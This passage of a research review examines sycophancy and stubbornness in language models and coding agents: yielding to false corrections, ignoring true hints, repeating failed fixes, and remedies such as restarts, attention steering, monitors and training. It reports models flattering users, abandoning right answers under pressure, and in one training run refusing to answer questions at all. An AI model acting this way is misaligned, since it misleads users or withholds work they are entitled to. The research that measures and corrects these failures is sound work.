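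| Claim | Llama, from the user | Llama, from a reliable source | Qwen, from the user | Qwen, from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, when the model was wrong | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| False, when the model was right | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |

If pruning only lowered d, it would reduce every shift for a given model by the same percentage. The user's claims and the reliable sources' claims did lose similar amounts of influence, but true and false claims did not. Pruning weakened Llama's response to true claims more than to false ones, which is the worse outcome, and did the opposite in Qwen. So even this crude intervention was somewhat selective, but not reliably in the right direction.

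The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, and selecting for plain factual recall gave about 1%. Deference to users and deference to reliable sources therefore seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

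Pruning did not consistently reduce flattery. Llama gave positive feedback on users' work about as often as before, and both models still validated most users who asked for personal advice. Flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Approval-seeking may explain flattery better than it explains deference on questions of fact.

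### Sticking and switching in clinical cases

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in 17 models, using two sets of medical exam questions and one set of difficult cases from JAMA's journals.

Their "stick-or-switch" test reveals the answer options gradually. The model first chooses between two options, then each later message offers another and asks the model to stick with its answer or switch. *Conviction* is the share of questions on which the model keeps the right answer through every wrong suggestion. If the researchers have removed the correct option, the right answer is "none of the above". To measure *flexibility*, they offer a model that has rightly chosen "none of the above" either the correct answer or another wrong one, and compare how often it switches to each.

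Longer conversations reduced conviction. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models' average score fell from 57.4% when they saw all the options at once to 41.0% when the options arrived in sequence. Small risks add up over several turns, since a model with a 10% chance of giving in at each of four turns would hold out only 66% of the time. "None of the above" was harder to defend, and the models kept it to the end on an average of 25.0% of questions. Guo and colleagues report this as a fall of 32.4 points, but they appear to measure it against accuracy on the original questions rather than against abstention, so the size of the fall is unclear.

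The flexibility results bear more directly on whether deference and discernment can come apart.

| Model | Exam: switched to wrong | Exam: switched to right | JAMA: switched to wrong | JAMA: switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% | 20.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 49.8% | 21.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.2% | 47.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
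| Average of 17 models | 36.3% | 65.7% | 47.7% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues describe many of the models as "blind switching", meaning that they adopt right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, and suspect sycophancy. The description fits only a few of them, mainly the three larger Qwen3 models and the models with about a billion parameters. Sycophancy is a doubtful explanation even for these Qwen3 models, because they accepted about half of the suggestions and a deferential model would accept nearly all of them. Qwen3 32B also kept the correct exam answer to the end only 5.9% of the time, close to the one in sixteen chance of getting four heads in four coin tosses. It may have been guessing, or had trouble with the format of the test.

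The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is hard to explain as a change in overall deference. GPT-5.2 accepted right suggestions about as often as GPT-4o, but on the JAMA cases it accepted less than half as many wrong ones. Better medical knowledge could account for this, since a model that knows more can judge each suggestion on its merits. The suggestions also gave no sign that the user believed them, so GPT-5.2 might do worse against a confident user.

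### Whether it is one disposition

The contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could come from confidence instead of deference. A model that is surer of its first answer will move less in response to any contradiction, whoever makes it. In the formula, a low rate of adopting claims could reflect either low starting odds on the rival answer or a low d. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their comparisons within a single model hold such differences fixed. That answers part of the objection, but an instruction not to give in to users might also make a model surer of its own answers.

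Shared weights also don't prove a shared cause. The pruned weights might help a model detect that someone has endorsed an option, while other weights determine how far the model trusts the endorsement. Similarly, earplugs make a person harder to fool and harder to teach, even though the person may judge liars and teachers quite differently. The damage was at least fairly specific, because the pruned models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

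Neither the pruning nor the instructions involved training, so they can't show that training moves both behaviours together. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) offers closer evidence because it tested interventions during training as well as afterwards. Interventions that made models yield less to unsupported pressure often made them update less when updating was warranted. This sometimes happened even when the training aimed to reduce yielding and preserve warranted updating. But the strength of the trade-off varied with the model and the task, and an attempt to steer the two behaviours separately brought modest gains. Another method, which steers a model's attention, reduces both unwarranted yielding and failure to update, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

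Training may not set the level of deference permanently, either. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people and asked models for personal advice with and without that background. A summary profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more sycophantic, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The result concerns flattery rather than deference on factual questions, but it shows that context can change how agreeable a model is without further training.

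The most damaging objection is that the two failures may be linked largely because the models had too little room to reason. Shapira and colleagues asked for only an option letter when they tested the four frontier models, and Guo and colleagues also asked for direct answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like products of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model can reason at length, they behave separately, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

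A higher rate of self-correction doesn't guarantee that challenging a model improves its overall accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and the user questions every answer, it has to correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it abandons right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. *Room to Reconsider* recommends checking for this effect before calling pushback harmful.

Coding agents usually have room to reason, and they can test a claim instead of just deciding whether to believe it. So an agent that ignores a correct hint won't necessarily resist a wrong one. But its general level of deference could still affect whether it tests the hint.

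## What helps without retraining

Each of the five explanations suggests its own remedy, so trying a remedy also tests its explanation. The test is a loose one because most remedies change several things at once.

### Keeping rival hypotheses in view

The easiest remedy for early commitment is to add a sentence to the prompt. In Handler and colleagues' tests, instructions to abstain or ask reduced premature answers. Several newer systems go further and make the model keep a written list of rival causes, then look for evidence that distinguishes between them.

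In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) built such a system for mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults. In their example, an apartment's water pump sometimes fails to start but runs normally once it does. The system is not given the cause, which is a degraded starting capacitor, a part that helps the motor begin to turn.

The system uses one model in three roles. A *reasoner* interviews the user, one question at a time, and proposes a diagnosis. An *investigator* lists possible causes from the user's first description, gives each a weight, and then goes through the answers in order, adjusting the weights. Before each adjustment, a *challenger* names an observation that would count against the cause with the highest weight. For example, normal water flow after the pump starts would count against a permanent blockage.

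The software adjusts the weights much as Bayes' rule would, but the model only estimates how well an answer fits each cause. The software also limits how much any single answer can favour one cause over another, to at most two to one. Suppose a blockage has a weight of 0.4, and a faulty pressure switch and a bad capacitor have 0.3 each. The strongest possible answer against the blockage would lower its weight to 0.25 and raise the other two to 0.375 each. An answer of "I don't know" changes nothing.

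The reasoner never sees the list or the weights, so it can reach a different diagnosis from the investigator. If the reasoner favours the pressure switch and the investigator favours the capacitor, the system asks whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch. Even when the two agree, the system keeps asking questions until every rival diagnosis has been challenged or it reaches the limit of 20. At the end, the reasoner's diagnosis stands unless the investigator cites an observation that supports a different one and a separate check confirms it.

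Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 solved cases from technical forums, with a model playing the user, and scored each diagnosis out of 100 for how closely it matched the reported solution. The system averaged 79.2. Without the system, the same model scored 72.8 when it reasoned and asked questions, and 67.3 when it answered immediately. The confidence intervals of the top two scores overlap, and the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosed the faults, played the user and graded the answers. However, the system's advantage was about as large when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the faults.

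Some other comparisons bear more directly on early closure. When the model weighed competing explanations without asking the user anything, it scored 67.5, no better than when it answered at once. A search method that produced 21 candidates per case but asked only half as many questions as the full system scored 61.5, although its candidates often included a much better diagnosis. Removing the challenger from the full system lowered the score by 5.2 points, while removing the weight adjustments lowered it by only 0.7. Longer lists of alternatives evidently help little without evidence to choose between them. That also fits the knowledge account, because the user's answers gave the model facts about the particular machine.

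The system treats a user's observations, such as "The pump hums but does not start," as evidence, while a theory such as "I think the valve is faulty" only adds a cause to consider. When the researchers added a wrong theory to ten cases, the system adopted it in two of them, and the average score fell from 80 to 76. They did not test correct theories, so the results don't show whether the same caution would make the system slow to use a good hint.

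*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* presents a stricter version of the list, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, for agents that run their own experiments. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, and only evidence that passes a validation check can change that probability. The agent may declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. In one run about crystal structures, an explanation that was plausible from textbook knowledge started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. The agent refined it, gave the new version a probability of 0.58, and then refuted that version too.

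In the three research tasks reported, though, the agent never overturned a hypothesis that had started above 0.7. The paper suggests that these hypotheses may have deserved their high priors, or that the agent may not have tested them rigorously enough. The payment agent in the earlier example gave the collision theory 0.80, so a registry might have recorded that mistake without correcting it.

An agent can guard against testing its hypothesis too gently by fixing predictions in advance. In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), several rival causal models each predict an experiment's result before the agent runs it, and the agent picks the experiments on which they disagree most. On a benchmark of unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5's explanations scored 75.1% with this system and 51.6% without it, and the agent needed fewer experiments with it.

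### Clearing away earlier attempts

Other remedies hide a model's earlier text or bar the model from reusing it. Hiding a first answer had mixed results in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, because Gemma then switched too readily. Gumaan used software to prevent a model with half a billion parameters from writing any exact call that had already failed. Repeats fell from 31% to 8% of the model's failed actions, but its success rate stayed at 42% of tasks. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not clearly reduce repetition, yet success rose to 58%. The reason for that rise is unclear with only 24 tasks, but for this tiny model repetition seems to have been more a symptom of failure than its main cause. *Feedback Friction* also reports only a partial gain from barring answers already tried.

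A more drastic remedy is to discard the conversation and start again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models, most of them small, a set of short Python exercises and up to five chances to debug each program. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt *t* as

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ was 0.77, so each attempt was less than half as effective as the one before. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. This decline alone does not prove that the models were stuck, because they would fix the easy faults first and have only the hard ones left.

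The evidence from restarts is stronger. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but wiped the conversation partway through, leaving only the original problem. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and Phi-4's from 93.3% to 96.3%. They tried two restart times; the later one helped all nine models, while the earlier one made two slightly worse. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue for always clearing the context, though its central estimate is based on one vendor's published success rates.

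On long tasks, restarting from scratch usually does harm. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents to estimate the effect of restarting. It simulated a restart by stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded attempt at the same task, which had to finish within the remainder of a shared token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting the half of the runs that looked least promising solved 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks than letting every run continue. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of settings tested.

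Restarting a short exercise loses little work, but restarting an agent 20,000 tokens into a repair can discard what it has learned about the codebase. It is also hard to know which runs to abandon. Srinivasan and colleagues' predictors could distinguish hard tasks from easy ones to some extent, but did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The restarts in this study were triggered by a statistical forecast, not by a sign such as repeated failures of the same fix, so the result does not rule out restarting an agent that is visibly stuck.

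In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured when a restart is worthwhile. They resumed each of a coding agent's failed runs from many different points and counted how often the agent then succeeded. Restarting is better once a fresh attempt with the remaining budget would succeed more often than continuing. Restarting at that point raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57.

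Restarting where an AI judge saw the first mistake lowered success by 0.03 to 0.08. At about two-thirds of the steps the judges marked, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. An error message may appear long after the agent has adopted the wrong idea, or it may report a slip that the agent can easily repair. The measurements took an average of 331 resumed runs for each failure, so they are useful for studying restarts but impractical for deciding whether to restart during ordinary work.

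Agents can also return to an earlier checkpoint with notes on what they have learned since. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent do this when it judges that it can make no further progress. The software restores the files and context from the checkpoint, then adds the agent's notes, such as hypotheses it has ruled out. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both succeeded more often this way than by continuing or by starting over with notes, and success rates levelled off earliest when the agents continued.

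Srinivasan and colleagues cite a similar result from another system. Restarts that kept the agent's earlier edits raised success from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarts from scratch reached only 66.8%. Both results suggest that an agent should discard its failed reasoning but keep its useful work. But AgentRewind depends on the agent noticing that it is stuck, which the payment agent never did.

### Turning attention from claims to evidence

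A model may search widely and have a clean context, yet still give a claim or a piece of evidence the wrong weight. He et al. tried to change that weight inside the model through *attention*, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. A standard attention layer divides a total of 100% among those earlier tokens, and tokens with larger shares have more influence.

Their benchmark, CoPE-Bench, presents each question in six conditions. In this invented example, the question asks for the capital of Australia.

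| Added to the question | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Canberra |
| The user says Canberra | Canberra |
| The user says Sydney | Canberra |
| A passage says Canberra | Canberra |
| A passage says Melbourne | Melbourne |
| The user says Sydney and a passage says Melbourne | Melbourne |

The last two rows show that the benchmark's conflicting "evidence" is deliberately false. The benchmark counts a model as updating when it replaces a correct answer with the false one in the passage. False answers make the source of a response easier to identify, since a model that answers Melbourne almost certainly took that from the passage and not from memory. But some of what the benchmark counts as stubbornness may be a reasonable refusal to believe a false claim, because one unsourced sentence is a poor reason to give up Canberra by the *ex ante* standard.

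SPAE, a method from He and colleagues, calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model reads the prompt and quotes, word for word, any text that presses a claim and any text that supplies relevant information. Software matches the quotations to tokens. In the second call, the model answers the original prompt while the software changes how much attention those tokens receive.

To weaken the user's claim, the software multiplies its attention weights by a factor α and rescales everything to 100%. A share *s* becomes

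αs / (1 − (1 − α)s).

The software then raises the passage's share by up to 50 percentage points, to a maximum of 70%. Suppose the claim has 40% of the attention, the passage 20% and everything else 40%. With α = 0.3, the setting for Qwen3.5-9B, the first step leaves the claim with 17% and the passage with 28%. The second step raises the passage to 70% and reduces the claim to 7%. Some of this model's layers keep a running memory instead of dividing up attention. In those layers, the software adjusts how strongly each marked token changes the memory.

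The researchers tested the method on questions that each unmodified model had answered correctly with nothing added. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, which had 182 such questions.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Updated to the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Rewriting the prompt to filter it | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| AutoPASTA, the strongest baseline | 30.8% | 58.2% |
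| SPAE with randomly chosen tokens | 30.2% | 42.0% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% |

With AutoPASTA, an earlier method that strengthens attention to automatically selected text, the model followed wrong claims more often than it did unmodified. The unmodified model is therefore the fairer comparison, and SPAE improved on it on both measures. Choosing the tokens at random made both results worse than leaving the model unmodified, so the gain depends on marking the right text. SPAE also had the best balance between the two behaviours in all five models tested, so a model can resist claims without becoming less responsive to evidence.

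SPAE reduced sycophancy much more than stubbornness. When only a passage contradicted the model, updating rose from 57.1% to 62.1%. When a user's claim and a passage both contradicted it, updating rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, while following the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%. The remaining answers, which followed neither, rose slightly from 33.5% to 36.3%. Most of the extra updates seem to have replaced answers that would have followed the user, not ones the model would have kept.

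The method might even make the payment agent worse. "Check the time zone conversion" comes without support, so the first call could mark it as pressure and the second would suppress it. The benchmark can't detect this harm because it leaves out questions that the model first got wrong, so a user's correct claim never corrects an error. The results for total suppression give some evidence of the danger, since accuracy with correct claims fell from 97.3% to 92.9% when the software removed all attention to the user's claims.

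He and colleagues also introduced the claim and the passage after the model had already answered, which is closer to a real correction. In this setting they also tested a simpler remedy, a system prompt explaining the difference between information and unsupported claims. When the claim and passage arrived together, Qwen3.5-9B updated 30.1% of the time without help, 52.6% with the prompt and 75.1% with SPAE. SPAE beat the prompt by an average of 13.2 points across the five models, but the prompt doesn't require access to a model's internals. The prompt also addresses both resisting unsupported claims and accepting good information, whereas in Shapira and colleagues' tests, instructions that only warned against sycophancy made models less responsive to good sources.

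### Redirecting an agent at work

Meta has tried automatic correction on its own developers' coding agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reads the record of a run every few steps while the agent keeps working. This model looks for departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops, and tool calls that keep failing. When it finds one, it writes a short correction, which the software inserts into the agent's context as a reminder hidden from the user. For example, if an agent keeps reopening an unchanged file, the second model reminds it to use the copy already in its history.

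A judging model rated the agent as recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one correction and 79.1% of those with several. Recovery meant the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it later finished the task. These rates have no comparison group, and some agents recovered before the correction reached them. The 90.9% figure is also partly circular, because a run that recovers is less likely to need a second correction.

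A 15-day trial that split live traffic into two equal groups gives a better estimate of Wink's effect, which was real but small. With Wink switched on, failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often.

Wink might have flagged the payment agent for repeatedly editing the same file or for failing to take up its user's feedback, but it does not check whether an agent's theory of a fault is correct. Agents can also ignore Wink's corrections, as the payment agent ignored its user's hint. In a sample of runs that had not recovered, Nanda and colleagues found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of cases.

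### What a user can do

Nobody has tested the following advice on an agent that is far into a task and committed to a wrong explanation, but each point has support from a related experiment.

A hint is more useful when the user includes the observation behind it. "The test fails only in the evening" is better than "check the time zone conversion" alone, because the agent can weigh the observation against the collision theory without deciding how far to trust the user. Marozzo and Liò's system changes its weights only in response to observations of this kind. Explanations from a physician also helped the models in *ER-Reason*.

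It also helps to ask the agent for a test that could disprove its current theory, and to have it write down beforehand which result would do so. The payment agent's user could ask for an evening run with only one process active. The gains from the challenger in the pump system and from advance predictions in EvoSCM support this approach. The request matters most when the agent is very confident, since the agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* never overturned hypotheses it was very confident in.

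Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that a slow agent is usually worth leaving alone while it is still trying new things. When an agent has tried two or three versions of the same fix, the user should consider starting a new session, keeping any edits that work and adding a short note of what the agent has ruled out. Gumaan's results suggest that it is better to describe the failures in plain words than to paste in the failed commands. For the payment test, the note could be: "Keeping the processes apart did not stop the failures. They happen only in the evening."

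## Training models to tell good corrections from bad ones

Prompts and restarts help one session at a time, while training changes a model's weights and so affects every session. But training a model to resist bad corrections can easily make it reject good ones too, and the reverse can happen just as easily. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar effect with instructions, where telling models not to be sycophantic also made them less willing to accept good information.

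Suppose users correct a model 100 times. Fifty of the corrections are true, and the other 50 are false because the model was already right. The model scores a point whenever it ends up with the right answer.

| Model | Points from 50 false corrections | Points from 50 true corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always yields | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts 20% of false and 80% of true corrections | 40 | 40 | 80 |

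A model that never yields to corrections would rank first on a test with only false corrections, scoring 50 out of 50, although it is no better overall than one that always yields. Training that rewards high scores on such a test pushes a model towards never yielding, while training on true corrections alone pushes it towards always yielding.

If a model accepts a share *t* of the true corrections and a share *f* of the false ones, its total is 50 + 50(*t* − *f*). Making the model more or less deferential in general raises or lowers *t* and *f* together. The total improves only if *t* − *f* increases, which requires the model to tell true corrections from false ones.

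### Why single attempts teach repetition

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model one attempt at each problem and rewards a correct answer, so the model gets no practice at responding to a wrong one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model this way on mathematics and then asked it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the problems it failed to solve in five attempts, it gave the same answer all five times.

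Their explanation is that single-turn training concentrates probability on few answers. If *q(y)* is the probability of answer *y*, two independent attempts agree with probability

Σ *q(y)*².

If a model has four equally likely answers, the chance that its second attempt repeats its first is 25%. If training moves 90% of the probability to one answer and splits the rest among the other three, the chance rises to 81%. This is useful when the favoured answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model will mostly repeat it. The calculation assumes the model ignores the feedback, so it explains why the model repeats answers by default, but not why telling it to "try again" doesn't change this. Liu and colleagues attribute this to lack of practice.

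They also compared other groups' released models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of attempts that produced a new answer fell in every case, from 78.0% to 65.7% for one 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion.

The remedy keeps the same problems but lets the model answer up to five times, with "try again" after each wrong answer. The reward is

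*R* = γⁿ − λ(1 − *E*/*T*)

where *n* is the number of the attempt that succeeds, *E* is the number of different answers the model gave, and *T* is the number of attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the first term is zero. With γ = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.125 on the third. The second term is a penalty for repetition, and λ sets its size.

After this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. It also improved on subjects outside its training, rising from 66.8% to 85.2% on MMLU. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would succeed by the fourth attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from eliminating options, and the remaining failures suggest the model still repeated answers.

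This is good evidence that training can reduce the repetition seen in *Feedback Friction*. But as expected from the count, nothing in the training discourages a model from giving up a right answer, because "try again" only ever follows a wrong one. The success rates can't measure whether a model would do this, because each exchange ends as soon as the answer is right.

### Learning when to leave an answer alone

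An older line of work asked models to find their own mistakes without outside feedback. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model solve a problem, then told it that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error it found. The model got the same instruction whether its solution was right or wrong, so it had to work out for itself whether the solution needed correcting.

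The researchers first tried fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on competition mathematics. In the table, "repaired" and "spoiled" are shares of all problems.

| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
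| Imitating repairs and right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, the researchers' method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The untrained model revised too readily, and training it only on examples of successful repairs made it change even more right answers to wrong ones. For the model in the third row, the researchers used training examples that paired wrong solutions with right ones, and added examples in which both solutions were right. That model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

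Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts produced much the same collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by answering correctly at first and then changing nothing, or by repairing a bad first answer. The first strategy is easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the model gets a new problem wrong.

SCoRe discourages the easy strategy in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so that it still has realistic mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second answer's reward, where each *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds 2 to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2. The bonus is zero when both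 answers are right or both are wrong.

In mathematics, most of the benefit came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model corrected wrong answers on only slightly more problems, 5.8% compared with 4.6% before training, although it also had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The gains in programming were more balanced. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, corrections of wrong answers rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

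Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and their models are now old. Their reward bonus still addresses a problem that any training on corrections has to solve, because it applies to the change of answer itself, rewarding changes for the better and penalising changes for the worse. But the model can't learn how much to trust a user's hint, because the training never gives it anyone else's claim to assess.

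### Training on both kinds of correction

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on both true and false claims from other speakers. Two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn the researchers generated several replies, some from a model told to accept the other's argument and some from one told to resist it, so each discussion branched.

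A reply scored one point if its answer was right, plus one point for each right reply that followed from it. A right reply with two right replies after it would score 3. If the alternative at the same point was wrong and led to one right reply, it would score 1, and the researchers would train the model to prefer the reply that scored 3. Even a bare "I disagree" could score well if the discussion then reached the right answer. Pairs of replies that favoured resisting a correction were more common than pairs that favoured accepting one, so the researchers removed some of the first kind to balance the two.

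Their test puts the count of 100 into practice. In half of the discussions, the model has the right answer and the other speaker argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the model is wrong and the other speaker is right.

| Training examples | Llama 8B: kept right answer | Llama 8B: corrected wrong answer | Llama 70B: kept right answer | Llama 70B: corrected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
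| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The smaller model behaved as expected from the count. Training it only to resist correction doubled the share of right answers it kept but cut the number of wrong answers it corrected by two-thirds. Training on both good and bad corrections raised its overall accuracy from 43.2% to 61.0%, and the larger model's from 58.0% to 74.6%. Resistance training alone failed to make the larger model resist correction, and its results varied widely between runs. In some runs, the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

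The researchers could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether the smaller trained model would change its answer, using the probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Once the two probabilities were known, whether the proposed answer was right made no significant difference either.

The training therefore seems to have taught the model to compare answers using its own knowledge. This works well for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer it failed to produce. It would work less well for the payment agent, which gives the collision a probability of 80% and the time zone 10%. If the agent compared only those probabilities, it would reject the user's hint. It would also have to learn how reliable the user is, and these discussions offered no reason to trust one speaker more than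 another.

#### Adding a step of reflection

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, found the same overcorrection in models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They first fine-tuned models on misleading remarks paired with the right answers. They then built a second training set of about 30,000 examples with both misleading and corrective remarks. In these examples, the model describes the image and considers whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective before answering. GPT-4o mini wrote the remarks and the reasoning.

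The last column below applies the count of 100 to their results for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Version | Accepted true corrections | Accepted false corrections | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.0% | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned to resist | 6.2% | 0.6% | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuned to reflect | 28.9% | 3.5% | 62.7 |
| Original model, prompted to reflect | 60.0% | 35.1% | 62.5 |

Training to reflect worked far better than training to resist, but it mostly lowered deference and barely improved on the original model's total. For a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the total fell slightly, from 61.2 to 59.3. The total may understate the method's benefit because it weights both kinds of error equally. Qwen2-VL accepted true corrections at about 2.6 times the rate of false ones before training and at more than eight times the rate afterward. A user who often makes mistakes would be better off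 with the trained model.

The reflection step itself helped the model accept true corrections. A version trained to describe the image and then answer without reflecting accepted only 10.2% of them. But reflection slowed the model, which took about seven and a half minutes to answer 1,200 questions instead of about two.

#### Rewarding the steps of an argument

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains models on false challenges and rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. Its method, SMART, first searches for many lines of reasoning about each question, exploring more branches where the model is less certain. It then rewards each step according to how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. For example, a step that narrows four equally likely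 answers to two lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1. A correct final answer earns a further reward.

SMART training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.2% to 59.6% when a user challenged right answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The model scored about the same when nobody challenged it. A second test added a tentative suggestion of the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 79.6% of these suggestions after SMART, 50.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, and 46.7% after fine-tuning against sycophancy.

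This result complicates the count, since a model trained on false challenges could still accept true corrections. One possible reason is that rewarding useful steps favours working out the answer over refusing to change it. The study does not report the untrained model's acceptance rate for true corrections, though the same model accepted 73.3% of them when prompted to think step by step. The two tests also differ in wording, since the challenge only expresses doubt while the correction supplies an answer. A model could do well on both by ignoring expressions of doubt and considering suggested answers, which is sensible but easier than judging suggestions against one another.

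Entropy falls just as much when a step makes the model sure of a wrong answer as when it makes the model sure of the right one. Only the final reward counts against the wrong answer, so the step reward could favor some of the steps that lead to premature closure.

#### When joint training falls short

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* provides the most direct test of training on both failures. It used preference training, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did, on four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One version of each model was trained to keep a right answer when a user objected without evidence, a second to replace a wrong answer when given a note supporting the right one, and a third to do both.

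On fact-checking questions, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist objections reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced updating on a supplied note by 53.7 points. Training it jointly to resist objections and to update on notes reduced yielding by 26.4 points and raised updating by 0.9. On questions about obscure people and works, joint training reduced yielding by 46.9 points and raised updating by 13.5. On mathematics, however, it raised yielding by 11.1 points and updating by 7.3.

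Joint training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before training and so had the least to gain. The paper also found that the two behaviours involve many of the same artificial neurons. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating. This overlap may explain why the behaviours are hard to separate through training, though shared neurons can still serve different purposes.

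Even the successes in this study may overstate how well models judge corrections, because the unsupported objections are always false and the notes are always true. A model could succeed by recognising the format, holding firm whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" and changing its answer whenever it reads "Here is a reference note". The test by Stengel-Eskin et al. is harder to pass this way because its true and false claims come from the same kind of argument. He et al. add that earlier evaluations of both failures lack cases in which a user's claim and a supplied passage support competing answers.

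### Training the update itself

All of these rewards depend on whether the final answer was right, but a warranted update can still lead to a wrong answer. In the payment example, an agent that followed Bayes' rule would still give the collision a probability of 53% after the hint. The true cause was the time zone, so the reward would penalise the agent for naming the collision, even though its reasoning was sound. This noise should average out over many examples, provided that hints are right about as often in training as in use.

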